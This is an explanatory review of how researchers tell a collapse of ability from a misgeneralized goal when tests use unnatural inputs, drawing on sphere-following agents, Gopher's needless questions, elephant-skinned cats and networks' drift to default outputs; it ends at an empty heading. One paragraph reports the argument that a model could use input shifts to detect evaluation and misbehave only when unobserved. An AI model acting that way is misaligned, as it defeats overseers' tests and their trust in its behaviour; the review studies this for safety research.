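# Telling a Breakdown of Ability from a Revealed Goal When Test Inputs Are Unnatural

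## Two explanations for odd behaviour on a strange input

Researchers often test what an AI system has learned by altering its inputs. They might move the reward in a video game, swap a word in a sentence, or give a picture of one animal the skin of another. If the system then behaves oddly, there are two possible explanations. The altered input may have revealed that the system was pursuing a different goal all along, or relying on a different feature, than its designers supposed. Or the input may have been so unlike anything in training that the system's abilities failed, in which case the odd behaviour is not evidence of any goal.

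*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports two tests at the AI company DeepMind in which one agent gave a clear example of each explanation. The agent came from earlier work on learning by imitation and had been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. It moves through a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit a set of coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes from one episode to the next, and the agent does not know it at the start. Reaching the correct next sphere earns a reward, reaching a wrong one brings a penalty, and the agent can observe its rewards so far. In training, a partner bot that knows the order sometimes goes round the spheres too, and may vanish partway through. The agent learned the easiest strategy, which is to follow the partner and remember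 the route. It usually visits the spheres correctly on its first try.

Shah and colleagues then flipped the agent's view vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent after that.

In the other test, the researchers left the agent's view unchanged but replaced its partner with an "anti-expert", a bot that always heads for a wrong sphere. The agent followed the bot closely and steered round obstacles as skilfully as before, and it was penalised repeatedly. The researchers would have liked it to follow at first, notice the penalties, and then start exploring for itself. In the videos on the project's *Goal Misgeneralization* page, which the team picked at random, the agent does far worse than a policy of random moves.

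The flipped view caused a breakdown. The abilities that the task needs stopped working, and no goal explains where the agent ended up. With the anti-expert, one short description ("follow the partner") explains the whole path, and the agent clearly still had the skill to follow. This is a revealed preference, meaning a goal or a reliance on some feature that an observer infers from what a system chooses when its options conflict. Training had never forced the agent to choose between following the partner and visiting the spheres in order, because doing one meant doing the other. The agent earned reward only for correct spheres, never for following as such.

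Even this case is not entirely clear-cut. Shah and colleagues remark that the agent could in principle tell from its rewards that it was going wrong, but it may not have learned to act on that information while following a confident partner.

Generalization is how a trained system's behaviour carries over to inputs it has not encountered before. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways it can go wrong. In capability misgeneralization, the system acts incompetently in the new setting. In goal misgeneralization, it competently advances a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues, whose formal definition comes later, use "goal" in a sense that does not require the system to represent the goal internally or desire to reach it.

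This thin sense of "goal" can also apply to systems other than game-playing agents. Shah and colleagues apply it to an image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant when the photograph had a ruler in it, which they read as a misplaced goal of detecting rulers. For a classifier, "reliance on rulers" is the more natural phrase. They also apply it to Gopher, a large language model. They showed Gopher ten worked sums, each with two unknown letters whose values it had to ask for, and then gave it sums with no unknowns. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked for the value of 6. After getting an answer, it gave the correct total, so it could still add, but it had learned to ask at least one question first.

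### Why testers build inputs that training never contained

A system's training distribution is the range of inputs it meets in training and how often each kind occurs. Testing on new inputs from the same distribution shows whether the system does well on them, but not why. If two features always occur together, a system will get the same score whichever one it relies on.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. An agent learns to find its way to the door in a series of mazes, and every door in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical rewards, and more testing in such mazes cannot show which one the agent learned. Testing it in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors can separate the two. If the agent finds its way through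 the maze to a red object, its goal was to reach red things, at least in mazes like these.

The same problem occurs less visibly in collections of text. One standard dataset asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the examples where it does. A system can exploit that pattern and still score well, since the test questions share it. As a remedy, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the people who built a dataset make small edits to its test items that change the correct answer but leave nearly everything else alone. A contrast set is a group of these closely matched items. In one example, a sentence correctly states that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. Changing the dogs to cats, or two dogs to three,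 makes the sentence false of the same picture. A system that relied on the general look of the sentence will still answer "true". Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored lower on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

Cue conflict is a more drastic edit, in which the tester builds an input where two features that agreed in training point to different answers. The best-known example is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The paper studied convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat. Geirhos and colleagues used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to fill a cat's outline with elephant skin. A standard network's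 top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, while people tend to call such an image a cat. Across 1,280 such images, counting only answers that matched one of the two cues, that network's answers matched the texture 77.9% of the time, while people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these networks have a strong bias towards texture, and for years many researchers took that as established. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes it. One objection is that the repainting covers the background as well as the animal, so texture fills far more of the picture than shape does. When Burgert, Stoll and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other, they found that the networks depended mostly on local shape. The elephant-skinned cat is still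 a good illustration of the method, but the texture bias it was used to show is not a settled finding.

To separate two features, each of these edits has to combine them in a way that training rarely or never did. If training had included many elephant-skinned cats labelled "cat", outline and skin would not have been interchangeable guides, and the test would have had nothing to reveal. Some strangeness is therefore unavoidable, though careful editing can limit it. Gardner and colleagues' edited sentences are still ordinary English, and a blue door is still a door, but a cat with elephant skin looks very different from anything in a photograph.

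Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. They acknowledged that networks tend to do badly after any large change in an image's appearance, so they designed the cue-conflict pictures to keep more natural statistics. Even so, a substantial fraction of those pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

Another of their results fits both explanations. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which removed the original textures but mostly kept the shapes. A network trained on ordinary photographs had the right label among its top five guesses 92.9% of the time on photographs and 16.4% of the time on the repainted versions. The repainted pictures still contained enough information to do much better, since the same type of network reached 79.0% on them when it was trained on repainted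 pictures. The network trained on photographs may have failed because it relied on texture that was now gone, or because it had never seen anything that looked like a painting.

One solution is to make the strange inputs familiar through training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) studies a related test, in which researchers delete words from a text to see which ones a model's answer depends on. Because the resulting text is unlike anything in training, the paper proposes training the model on two versions of every example, one intact and one with most of the words removed, both with the same label. The model then handles text with missing words much better, and its answers on such text are easier to interpret. But the researcher is now studying a model with a different training history. For cue conflict, the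 fix would defeat the purpose, since somebody would have to label the elephant-skinned cat as either a cat or an elephant, and training on that label would teach the model the preference that the test was meant to measure.

### Where the distinction comes from

Hubinger and colleagues considered trained systems that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. That objective comes from training rather than from the programmers, and it may match the intended one only on the training distribution. They warned that in a new setting, such a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

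Two months later, Mikulik (2019), one of the five co-authors, turned this remark into a general scheme in *2-D Robustness*. Mikulik observed that researchers usually treat robustness as one quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working away from its training distribution. That scale cannot distinguish a system that "simply breaks" from one that competently achieves the wrong objective, because both score badly. Mikulik proposed two axes instead, roughly capabilities and alignment, and linked the two failures to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's earlier terms "benign" and "malign". Mikulik also acknowledged that the two axes lack an obvious measurement, unlike the single scale, and this weakness remains.

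The names took a few years to settle. A later post, *clarifying inner alignment terminology*, called the two properties capability robustness and objective robustness. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey followed this usage in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which described "objective robustness failures". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) had adopted Shah and colleagues' term when they published the full set of experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their conference slides compare the two failures in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent lost its ability to play when the researchers changed the screen's contrast. When they moved the coin from its usual place at the end of the level, the agent still ran capably to the end but generally ignored the coin.

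One reader of the terminology post, in a comment drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, saw no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness and expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity. Langosco and colleagues argue that capability and goals can be separated in reinforcement learning, where capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works and the goal to understanding what earns reward. But they think the diagnosis is hard for image classifiers, which have no such division.

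### Why the diagnosis matters

A fix for one of these failures can make the other worse. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with a system that plans using two learned parts. One part predicts the outcome of each possible action. The other scores the predicted outcomes, and the system picks the plan with the highest score. If the system does badly in a new setting because its predictions are poor there, improving them should help. If the predictions are fine but the scoring is biased, better predictions make the system more efficient at reaching outcomes nobody wanted. Work that would normally count as improving generalization may be useless or harmful in that second case.

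For example, if someone mistook the sphere agent's habit of following the anti-expert for clumsiness, they might give it more practice at navigation, and would get an agent that collects penalties faster. The agent's makers suggested a more sensible remedy, training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns when following leads to reward. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who saw the agent stuck under a flipped view and concluded that it "prefers" the top of the map would try to correct a preference that does not exist.

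The two kinds of failure also differ in how much harm they can do. In the sphere world, doing nothing or moving at random usually ends with a score of 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert leads to a large negative score. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes. This is why Mikulik suggested that people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation than to pursue the wrong objective skilfully.

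Sometimes the same remedy helps with both a breakdown of ability and a misguided goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that set themselves targets and work towards them, with a component that judges whether a proposed target is feasible. Making that judgement more accurate reduces both failures, because it depends on understanding what the agent can do and also leads the agent to favour fewer misguided targets. A developer with such a fix can make some progress without diagnosing the failure, but Ngo and colleagues' planner shows why that is not a safe general policy.

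A third possibility is that the system understands a strange input and treats it as a test or a puzzle. People do this with a picture of an elephant-skinned cat, where they can see both animals and have to decide which one to report. Burgert and colleagues suspect that small silhouettes on the answer buttons in the original experiment nudged people towards shape. An AI system might also treat a strange input as a test. Ngo and colleagues argue that a model with enough knowledge of its own situation could use a shift in its inputs to work out whether it is in training or in a simulation, and to judge which misbehaviour would be penalised. They cite a precursor from 2001, in which a population of simulated organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards.

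## Definitions that separate a wrong goal from a lost ability

Anyone who watches the sphere agent follow a bad guide and then jam at the top of the map can tell the two failures apart. Harder cases need a criterion, and there are two main proposals. Langosco and colleagues compare how well a goal and a fixed rule each explain a system's path. Shah and colleagues also ask whether the system could still do what its designers wanted.

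### Goal-seekers against fixed rules

Langosco and colleagues took their comparison from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some things from their mechanics and others from what they seem to want. Physics is the better guide to a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when an observer describes it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by what it optimises. Both descriptions are always possible, so they are compared by how well they predict the system's behaviour.

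To make this precise, let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions in one run. Langosco and colleagues define two probabilities for it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

In the first line, $R$ is a reward function representing one possible goal. The prior, $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, is how probable the observer considers that goal before seeing any behaviour, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the chance that a system pursuing $R$ would produce exactly this trajectory. The sum is therefore an average, or "mixture", over many imagined goal-seekers. The second line is the same kind of average over fixed policies $d$, which are rules for choosing an action based on the system's current situation.

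Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there. If the reward is low and the fixed policies give those trajectories the higher probability, the failure is one of capability. An observer who initially considers both explanations equally likely can compute the probability that the policy is an agent as $p_{\text{agt}} / (p_{\text{agt}} + p_{\text{dev}})$.

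Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20 by 20 grid, where a system can move up, down, left or right. Every accessible square is a possible goal, and all are equally probable at the start. Each imagined goal-seeker takes a best step towards its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other step otherwise, and the calculation averages over every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. The fixed policies have the same error rule, but their moves are based only on the type of cell ahead in the direction of their last move.

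The researchers scripted the paths for this test instead of training a system. One script takes the shortest route to a goal that is always in the same place, as in training. A "wrong goal" script still takes the shortest route to that place after the goal has moved. The "broken" script imitates a policy that has memorised a single route and cannot navigate anywhere else. It moves randomly for up to 50 steps, and if it reaches the memorised route, it follows that route to the end. A "robust" script always finds the goal. The probability of any whole path is tiny, so the results are given as negative logarithms, where a smaller number means a better explanation.

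| Scripted path | Goal-seekers, $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | Fixed policies, $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Reported probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Broken | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The gap for the wrong-goal path is 15.9, so that path is $e^{15.9}$, or about eight million, times as probable under the goal-seekers as under the fixed policies. Its reward is also low, so it meets the definition of goal misgeneralization. The broken path is more probable under the fixed policies, but the gap is only about 3, a factor of roughly 20.

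The fixed policies explained the broken path about as well as blind guessing would. Fifty moves picked at random from four directions have a probability of $4^{-50}$, and the negative logarithm of that is about 69.3. Orseau and colleagues found something similar for a walk of 100 random steps, which scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent, when guessing would give 138.6. By contrast, their system that ran in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent, and a simple rule does describe its behavior. A verdict of "device" can therefore mean either that the system follows a rule or that neither mixture explains its behavior, so it would be sensible to report how both mixtures compare with chance.

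The scripts also made the test easy, because wandering at random is a clear case of breakdown and taking the shortest route to the wrong square is a clear case of a wrong goal. The table confirms that the formula works on clear cases, but it doesn't show that the formula can settle disputed ones.

### How the observer's assumptions affect the verdict

The prior over goals can decide whether a system counts as an agent or a device. In one path that Orseau and colleagues examined, the system heads for one coloured balloon but turns towards another before reaching it. If each agent may have only one goal, agents score 92.1 and devices 64.5 (lower is better), so the system counts as a device. If agents may occasionally switch goals, their score falls to 30.3 and the system is an agent beyond reasonable doubt. Langosco and colleagues left switching out, so their version might class a system that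 competently changes course as a broken one.

Someone can always invent a goal that fits, such as "trace exactly this path", but the prior cancels the advantage of the fit. There are $4^{50}$ possible sequences of fifty moves, so an observer who allows a separate, equally probable goal for each must give each goal a weight of $4^{-50}$. A perfect fit is then no better than guessing each move at random. Spreading belief over 400 squares instead lowers the log score by at most $\ln 400$, or about 6 units, which a purposeful path soon makes up. But the observer still has to choose the short list of goals. If it includes every square, a policy that drifts into a corner and stays there could be mistaken for one whose goal was the corner.

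Orseau and colleagues considered a more principled prior, which weights each hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that expresses it. But a device description can include a general-purpose planner and a goal, so it never has to be longer than the agent description by more than the planner's length. On a long enough record, that fixed difference hardly matters, and the contrast between the two fades. They suggested penalizing computation time as well. But agents in their scheme get their planning without penalty, so everything may start to look like an agent, and they proposed a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They acknowledge that the output is a subjective probability, relative to an observer's background knowledge and computing power.

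The calculation is infeasible for most systems. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. One way to find out how a system pursuing goal $R$ would behave is to train a new system on $R$ and watch it, but that would take a training run for every candidate goal. In their CoinRun and maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues named a plausible goal and checked whether the agent's behaviour fitted it.

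*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes that check more systematic with two measurements. Scores on levels where the intended goal and the suspected proxy agree show whether the policy can play at all. On levels where the two goals differ, the researchers scored the policy by both. The policies played capably on the first kind of level, and their proxy scores on the second suggested that they had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy. This method needs no prior, but the tester has to have guessed the proxy, because skilful pursuit of a goal that nobody thought of would look like incompetence.

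Mathematical work can avoid the guessing by stipulating both goals in advance. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines two goals as ambiguous if exactly the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. They diverge substantially if, in some other environment, every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is very bad for the intended one. Goal misgeneralization occurs in that environment if the system is robustly capable with respect to the unintended goal. This definition is useful for proving theorems, but someone who can observe only the system's behaviour cannot determine either goal from it.

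### Ability as quick tunability

None of these criteria requires the system to be able to pursue the intended goal. If the sphere agent had never learned to work out the order of the spheres without a partner, it would still follow the anti-expert skillfully and collect penalties, which would meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, because they require the system to have the ability it fails to use.

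Their definition of ability is about what a system could easily be brought to do. A model is capable of task X in setting Y if someone can quickly tune it to perform X well in Y, relative to learning X from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the prompt, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well with no tuning at all. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, in the test setting,

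- the model has the abilities needed to achieve the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

For their own examples, Shah and colleagues added the condition that the other goal be a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible. This condition matters because a little retraining on upside-down images might well teach the sphere agent to navigate with a flipped view. By their definition, the agent would then have been "capable" in that setting all along, even while it sat uselessly at the top of the map. The case doesn't count as goal misgeneralization because no interesting goal fits the behaviour. An ability can be present in a system, in the sense of being easy to recover, and still fail to work on the current input.

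The definition is clearest in a toy example from Shah and colleagues. An assistant books flights by giving weights to cost, number of stops and whether any flight is at night. Alice dislikes all three, but the few bookings she has shown the assistant also fit weights that favor expensive night flights. The assistant happens to learn those weights and books her the worst flight available. Anyone can tune it by changing three numbers, so it is capable of booking what Alice wants but has the wrong goal. It is not capable of choosing the flight with the least daytime travel, because it cannot represent that feature.

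Shah and colleagues based their definition on one in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Under that earlier definition, a model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, and it can both produce A and distinguish situations where users want A from those where they want B. Shah and colleagues' definition lacks the last condition. To test Codex, the Codex researchers gave the model three solved problems followed by a new one. It wrote worse code when the solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The gap grew with the size of the model.

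However, Codex had shown its ability after good examples, and the question was what it could do after bad ones. The paper itself raises the objection that if the buggy prompts were far enough from the training data, they might have thrown the model off, leaving it incapable of good code in that situation. It replies that the bugs were ordinary, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, and that the public code Codex learned from is full of them. This is a good reply for Codex, but it doesn't work for a classifier shown a cat with elephant skin, because that image is unlike its training data.

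Harding and Sharadin (2024) illustrate the general point with an example about antiques in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* If Kevin can spot forged Yuan dynasty vases, that is evidence about whether he can spot forged Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Similarly, success on normal inputs is weak evidence of ability on very strange ones.

### How quick is quick?

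Shah and colleagues call their definition provisional and the meaning of "quick tuning" "a thorny question", and they give no threshold. If a trained agent masters the flipped view in a tenth of the time a new agent would need, it has evidently kept something, but it is unclear whether it kept the ability to navigate or just a head start in relearning it. Small retraining experiments can measure how fast the agent adapts, but researchers still have to choose what speed counts as quick.

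Researchers disagree about when a model has an ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the behaviour takes explicit training. An ability that returns after brief fine-tuning would therefore be present for Shah and colleagues but absent on this account, so the same failure would move from the wrong-goal category to the lost-ability one.

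In Harding and Sharadin's rival account, which does not mention speed, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This fits the diagnosis, since a system with a wrong goal could succeed but is in effect not trying. The difficulty is then to say what trying means for a network. Harding and Sharadin also identify a language model by its architecture and parameters, the numbers set by training. Fine-tuning changes those numbers, so on their view a success after fine-tuning belongs to a different, if closely related, model. Prompting does not raise this problem because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

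Researchers can also measure ability without tuning. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, breaks a task into steps and tests the model on one step when the results of the earlier steps are supplied. It defines natural capability as the success rate with nothing supplied, intrinsic capability as the success rate with correct earlier results, and resilience capability as the success rate with false ones. For example, a model might have to read the heights of two bars in a distorted chart and then say which is taller. If it fails on the chart but succeeds when given the correct heights, it can still compare them, and the breakdown is in reading the chart. This method locates a breakdown more precisely than tuning does, but it works only for tasks that can be divided into steps.

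### Gopher's redundant question

Gopher, the language model that produced a question about the value of 6 before adding 6 and 2, is a good test case for these definitions because there are reasons to support either diagnosis. Shah and colleagues gave it sums with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number, and measured how likely it was to continue with a question or an answer. All ten worked examples had two unknowns, but Gopher generalized correctly to sums with one and three. With no unknowns, it still tended to produce a question first. Given 9 − 8, for example, it produced a question about the value of 8 before giving the right answer.

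Much of Gopher's behaviour supports Shah and colleagues' diagnosis of a wrong goal. If it had merely been copying the form of its examples, it should have asked two questions every time, but it did not. Its needless questions were well formed and were about a number in the sum. It also used the reply, and its arithmetic was mostly correct, though it made occasional mistakes, including on sums with unknowns.

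Gopher's request for the value of 6 may reflect a breakdown of ability, since nobody who understands what an unknown is would ask for it. Gopher may have had the intended goal, to ask for whatever is missing and then answer, but lacked the ability to recognise that nothing was missing. The prompt began by mentioning sums with "zero or more unknown variables", so a model that had understood it should have answered without asking anything.

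Given −1 + g, Gopher asked for the value of g and then answered, without asking for the value of −1. This counts against the breakdown reading, because Gopher could tell a letter from a number when both were present. But picking out the most likely unknown may be easier than noticing that there is none, and the transcripts don't rule out that explanation.

The natural way to apply Shah and colleagues' definition is to change the prompt and see whether Gopher then answers sums with no unknowns at once. If it did, quick tuning would have brought out the ability. Rewording the instructions and leaving the ten examples alone would be a fairer test than adding a worked sum with no unknowns. Gopher learned this task from its prompt, so a new example would also be training data and might teach the missing skill instead of revealing it. On the present evidence the wrong-goal reading is better, as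 long as "goal" means only a rule that Gopher followed competently. Gopher is close to the thermostat, because the rule "Reply to a new sum with a question" describes its fault just as well as a goal would.

Langosco and colleagues' definition is hard to apply here because it needs a reward and a set of rival goals and policies with probabilities attached, and a language model continuing a prompt comes with none of these.

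### When a wrong goal damages ability

Both definitions assume that a failure can be classed as either a wrong goal or a lost ability. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, doubts that this holds outside the laboratory, because a wrong goal often comes with a loss of ability. For example, the skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers had a misplaced goal, and it will also be bad at detecting malignancy in more varied photographs.

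Shah and colleagues list the ruler classifier as an example of goal misgeneralization, but their own definition may not cover it. They describe its intact ability as "image feature detection", while their definition requires the abilities needed for the intended goal, which was to detect tumours. If the network learned useful features of lesions but gave them too little weight, a little tuning should make it use them, and the example fits the definition. If rulers were such an easy guide that it never learned much about lesions, there is no tumour-detection ability to recover, and the failure is one of capability. The classifier might give the same answers to the same photographs in both cases.

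A lack of ability can also produce a bad goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent that sets its own targets has to judge whether it can reach them, and that this judgement is a skill that may fail to generalize. An agent that moves efficiently towards an impossible target is pursuing the wrong goal because it misjudged what it could do. In such cases, saying which part failed first is more informative than labelling the failure either a wrong goal or a lost ability.

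Hadshar adds that the published examples demonstrate only behavioural goal misgeneralization, because observers saw what the systems did but not what happened inside them. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, agreed in an interview for the review that the system may just be following a wrong heuristic, and that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal".

The problem persists. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 recent studies on how well they support claims about dangerous properties of AI systems. They assessed only one study of goal misgeneralization, and concluded that the behaviour in it might instead be random or inconsistent. They also thought the definition of goal misgeneralization seemed to combine several distinct failures.

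### Can a classifier have a goal?

An image classifier takes no actions. It labels pictures, and its labels don't affect which picture comes next. Shah and colleagues' thin sense of "goal" still covers it, and they interpret several well-known failures this way besides the ruler case. One classifier, trained on pictures in which wolves always had snow around them, labeled animals as wolves if there was snow and huskies if there wasn't. On their reading, its goal was to detect snow. Another was more likely to report pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients, so its goal was to identify the hospital.

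In the sense of the agents-and-devices test, the word "goal" adds little to a description of the snow classifier. A purely reactive system can still count as an agent under this test. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. But winning takes a long series of moves against an opponent's resistance, and the snow classifier has no comparable outcome to bring about. "It aims to say 'wolf' when there is snow" and "it says 'wolf' when there is snow" make the same predictions at about the same length, so the test does not favor either description.

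Langosco and colleagues think the diagnosis is hard for classifiers, and they use adversarial examples to illustrate this. These are pictures altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial examples exploit a bug in the network or real patterns in the data that the network uses and people do not notice. In this report's terms, the disagreement is about whether the classifier broke down or revealed what it relies on.

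A tester can check whether a classifier relies on a particular feature, such as a ruler, by adding one to many photographs of lesions without changing the lesions themselves. If the labels change in the same direction across the photographs, the classifier relies on rulers, whether or not that reliance counts as a goal. If the labels scatter, or match neither the lesion nor the ruler, the edit has probably stopped the classifier from working.

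## Why breakdown can look orderly and real reliance can look senseless

Checking whether labels are consistent or scattered, as in the ruler test, is a reasonable start, but it can mislead. A network that has lost the information it needs can still give the same answer to many different pictures, and one that is using real patterns from its training data can give answers that look absurd to people.

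### The default output

Someone who has to guess the label of a photograph without seeing it does best by going with how common each label is. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that neural networks tend to fall back on this kind of blind guess as their inputs become less like the training data. They call the best blind guess the optimal constant solution. It is the single output $f$ with the lowest average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) over all the training labels $y_i$:

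$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

For an ordinary classifier, the constant output that minimizes training loss gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. For a network trained to minimize squared error when predicting a number, it is the average label. A network's default output, the one it moves towards when the input carries little usable signal, is often close to this constant.

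A small example shows how the drift can look like a preference. Suppose a classifier's training set has 900 cats and 100 elephants, so the best guess without seeing the picture is a 90% probability of "cat". In simplified form, the classifier adds two numbers to get the log-odds of "cat", the natural logarithm of the probability of "cat" divided by the probability of "elephant". The first number is $\ln(900/100) \approx 2.2$ for every picture. The second is the evidence in the picture, say −6 for a clear photograph of an elephant. The table shows what happens if an edit weakens that evidence without reversing it.

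| Evidence remaining | Log-odds of "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3.8 | 2% |
| 50% | −0.8 | 31% |
| 25% | 0.7 | 67% |
| 0% | 2.2 | 90% |

The label flips once less than about 37% of the evidence remains. Suppose a tester shows this classifier 100 cat outlines filled with elephant skin, and the pictures are so strange that the classifier gets no evidence from them. It answers "cat" 100 times, and the tester reports that it relies entirely on shape. But it would also answer "cat" every time for elephant outlines filled with cat fur, which would make it seem to rely entirely on texture. Testing both combinations exposes the mistake. If training had included as many elephants as cats, the constant would be zero, and any remaining traces of evidence would decide each label, so the same breakdown could look random.

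A real network has many layers, but Kang and colleagues found that something similar happens inside it. At any given layer, the computation has the form

$$f(x) = g\big(\sigma(W\phi(x) + b)\big)$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for the features that the earlier layers have extracted from the input $x$, $W$ for the layer's weights, and $b$ for its biases, which are constants that the layer adds regardless of the input. The function $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear step, and $g$ is the rest of the network. After training, the weights respond mainly to a small set of directions, and the features of training images lie largely along them. The features of an unfamiliar image overlap less with those directions, so $W\phi(x)$ comes out smaller. The loss builds up from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output.

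Kang and colleagues measured this in a network for handwritten digits, using rotated digits, and in a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using added noise. In the later layers, $W\phi(x)$ shrank as the rotation or noise increased. They also calculated what each network would output if the signal reaching a late layer were zero, and found it was close to the best constant guess. A theorem about a simplified type of network partly explains this. In that type of network, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network classifies correctly by the narrowest margin. The bias therefore matches the class balance only if those examples have the same balance as the rest.

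The broader test covered eight datasets. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches of objects that the network knew from photographs, blurred faces, skin images from another country and product reviews by different customers. To measure how strange each test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell its items from the training items. They also measured how far the main network's outputs were from the best constant guess. This distance tended to shrink as the inputs got stranger, for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models. Some networks also predicted a variance for their estimates, and it grew on stranger inputs, as the constant guess requires. This is evidence that the networks were not merely producing smaller numbers.

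The default depends on the loss as well as on the data. In one version of the CIFAR-10 task, the network predicted the reward for each answer, where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. Choosing any one of the ten classes blindly earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, the network abstained more often. It needs no estimate of its own ignorance to behave this way, although an observer might call the behavior caution, and the rewards did make abstaining the sensible fallback.

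The drift has exceptions, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict exactly when it will occur. One exception occurred in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant guess. Adding random dots moved them away from it, towards older ages, and the features inside the network grew instead of shrinking. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If they are right, the blur caused a breakdown, while the dots revealed the network's reliance on texture, even though a speckled face is also far from anything in training.

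### Blind guesses in language models

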